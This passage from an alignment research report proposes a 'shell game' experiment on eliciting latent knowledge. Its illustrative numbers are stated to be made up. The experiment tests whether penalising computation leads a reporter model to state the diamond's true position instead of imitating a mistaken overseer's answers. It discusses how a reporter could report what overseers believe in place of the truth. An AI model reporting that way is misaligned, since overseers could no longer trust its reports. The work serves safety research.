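The experiments by Burns and colleagues and the 2026 study *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, both described earlier, include parts of what a test of the expensive-overseer defense needs. Such a test must also control how much computation it takes to imitate the overseer and penalize the reporter for the computation it uses.

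### A shell game

The following experiment is original to this report, and its numbers are made up. A diamond lies under one of five cups. A robot arm swaps pairs of cups in the dark, between 10 and 1,000 times. When the lights come on, the cups look the same except that the one with the diamond casts a slightly different shadow. A predictor that forecasts the picture from the list of swaps has to compute where the diamond is.

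The overseer is a program that traces the swaps with the help of assistants, each of which handles part of the list. It takes one step per swap, so the experimenters know how much computation it needs. On a certain command, a trapdoor moves the diamond to the next cup. The overseer doesn't account for the trapdoor, but the predictor does, because it trains on pictures of games in which the trapdoor opens.

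The reporter takes the predictor's internal state as input and outputs a cup. The experimenters train it on the overseer's answers to games without the trapdoor, where the overseer is always right, then test it on games with the trapdoor that the overseer gets wrong. If the question were yes-or-no, such as "Is it under cup 3?", every wrong answer would match the overseer's. With five cups, a reporter that guesses at random will match the overseer only 20 percent of the time.

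Tracing every game twice would cost the overseer more without making it harder to imitate, so the experimenters have to make the games longer. They would vary five things:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Longest game in training | 10, 100 or 1,000 swaps |
| Labels | 1,000, 100,000 or 10 million |
| Speed penalty | None, light or heavy |
| Reporter's starting parameters | Random, or from a distilled copy of the overseer |
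| A player who reaches for a cup | Absent, or visible to the camera |

That makes 108 combinations, or 540 training runs with five repeats of each. The visible player makes the same mistakes as the overseer and reaches for the cup where she thinks the diamond is. The predictor therefore has to infer her belief, as with the owner in the SmartVault, and a reporter could look it up.

Before the main runs, the experimenters would estimate T and S by training one reporter on the true answers and another on the overseer's answers, then finding the least computation each needs to match its labels 99 percent of the time. Both sets of labels would include games with the trapdoor. The experimenters would also train a copy of the overseer with no speed penalty, to check that a model that uses no more computation than the predictor can reproduce the overseer's answers. If no such copy existed, getting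 an honest reporter wouldn't show that the two hopes are compatible.

The earlier condition for the translator to win, λ × (S − T) > ε × c, gives a testable prediction. Suppose the penalty is 0.0001 per step, a wrong answer adds a loss of 1, and the simulator needs one more step per swap than the translator. The translator should then win until about 1 percent of the labels are wrong in games of 100 swaps, and until about 10 percent are wrong in games of 1,000 swaps. The experimenters can check this by adding trapdoor games, labeled with the overseer's wrong answers, to the training set.

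The prediction depends on what counts as a step. A network can combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing 1,000 swaps in about ten rounds. If the penalty counts rounds instead of operations, the translator can tolerate wrong labels on only about 0.1 percent of the questions. The experimenters should try both penalties.

| What the reporter does in trapdoor games | Most likely explanation |
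|---|---|
| Names the true cup only when games are long and there is a speed penalty, even though a cheap copy of the overseer exists | The defense works, and it is compatible with amplification |
| Names the true cup even without a penalty | Honesty generalized for some other reason |
| Names the overseer's cup whenever it starts from the distilled copy, however long the games are | Distillation defeats the defense |
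| Names the overseer's cup only when the player is visible | The predictor's model of people provides the shortcut |
| Names neither cup reliably | The reporter failed to generalize at all |

A reporter might also name the true cup in long games and the overseer's cup in short ones, because ten swaps take little work to trace. Such a reporter would be unsafe but would still contain a direct translator. To detect it, the experimenters should vary the length of the training games and report results for each length separately.

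Even if the experiment with cups succeeded, it wouldn't test the hardest part of ELK, because the predictor probably represents the diamond's position in a form that is easy to read, which keeps T small. A second version could replace each cup with a pattern of cells in the Game of Life and make the patterns larger with each run. This would increase T without changing the number of swaps, and the experimenters could then measure how much longer the games must be before the reporter goes back to identifying the true cup.
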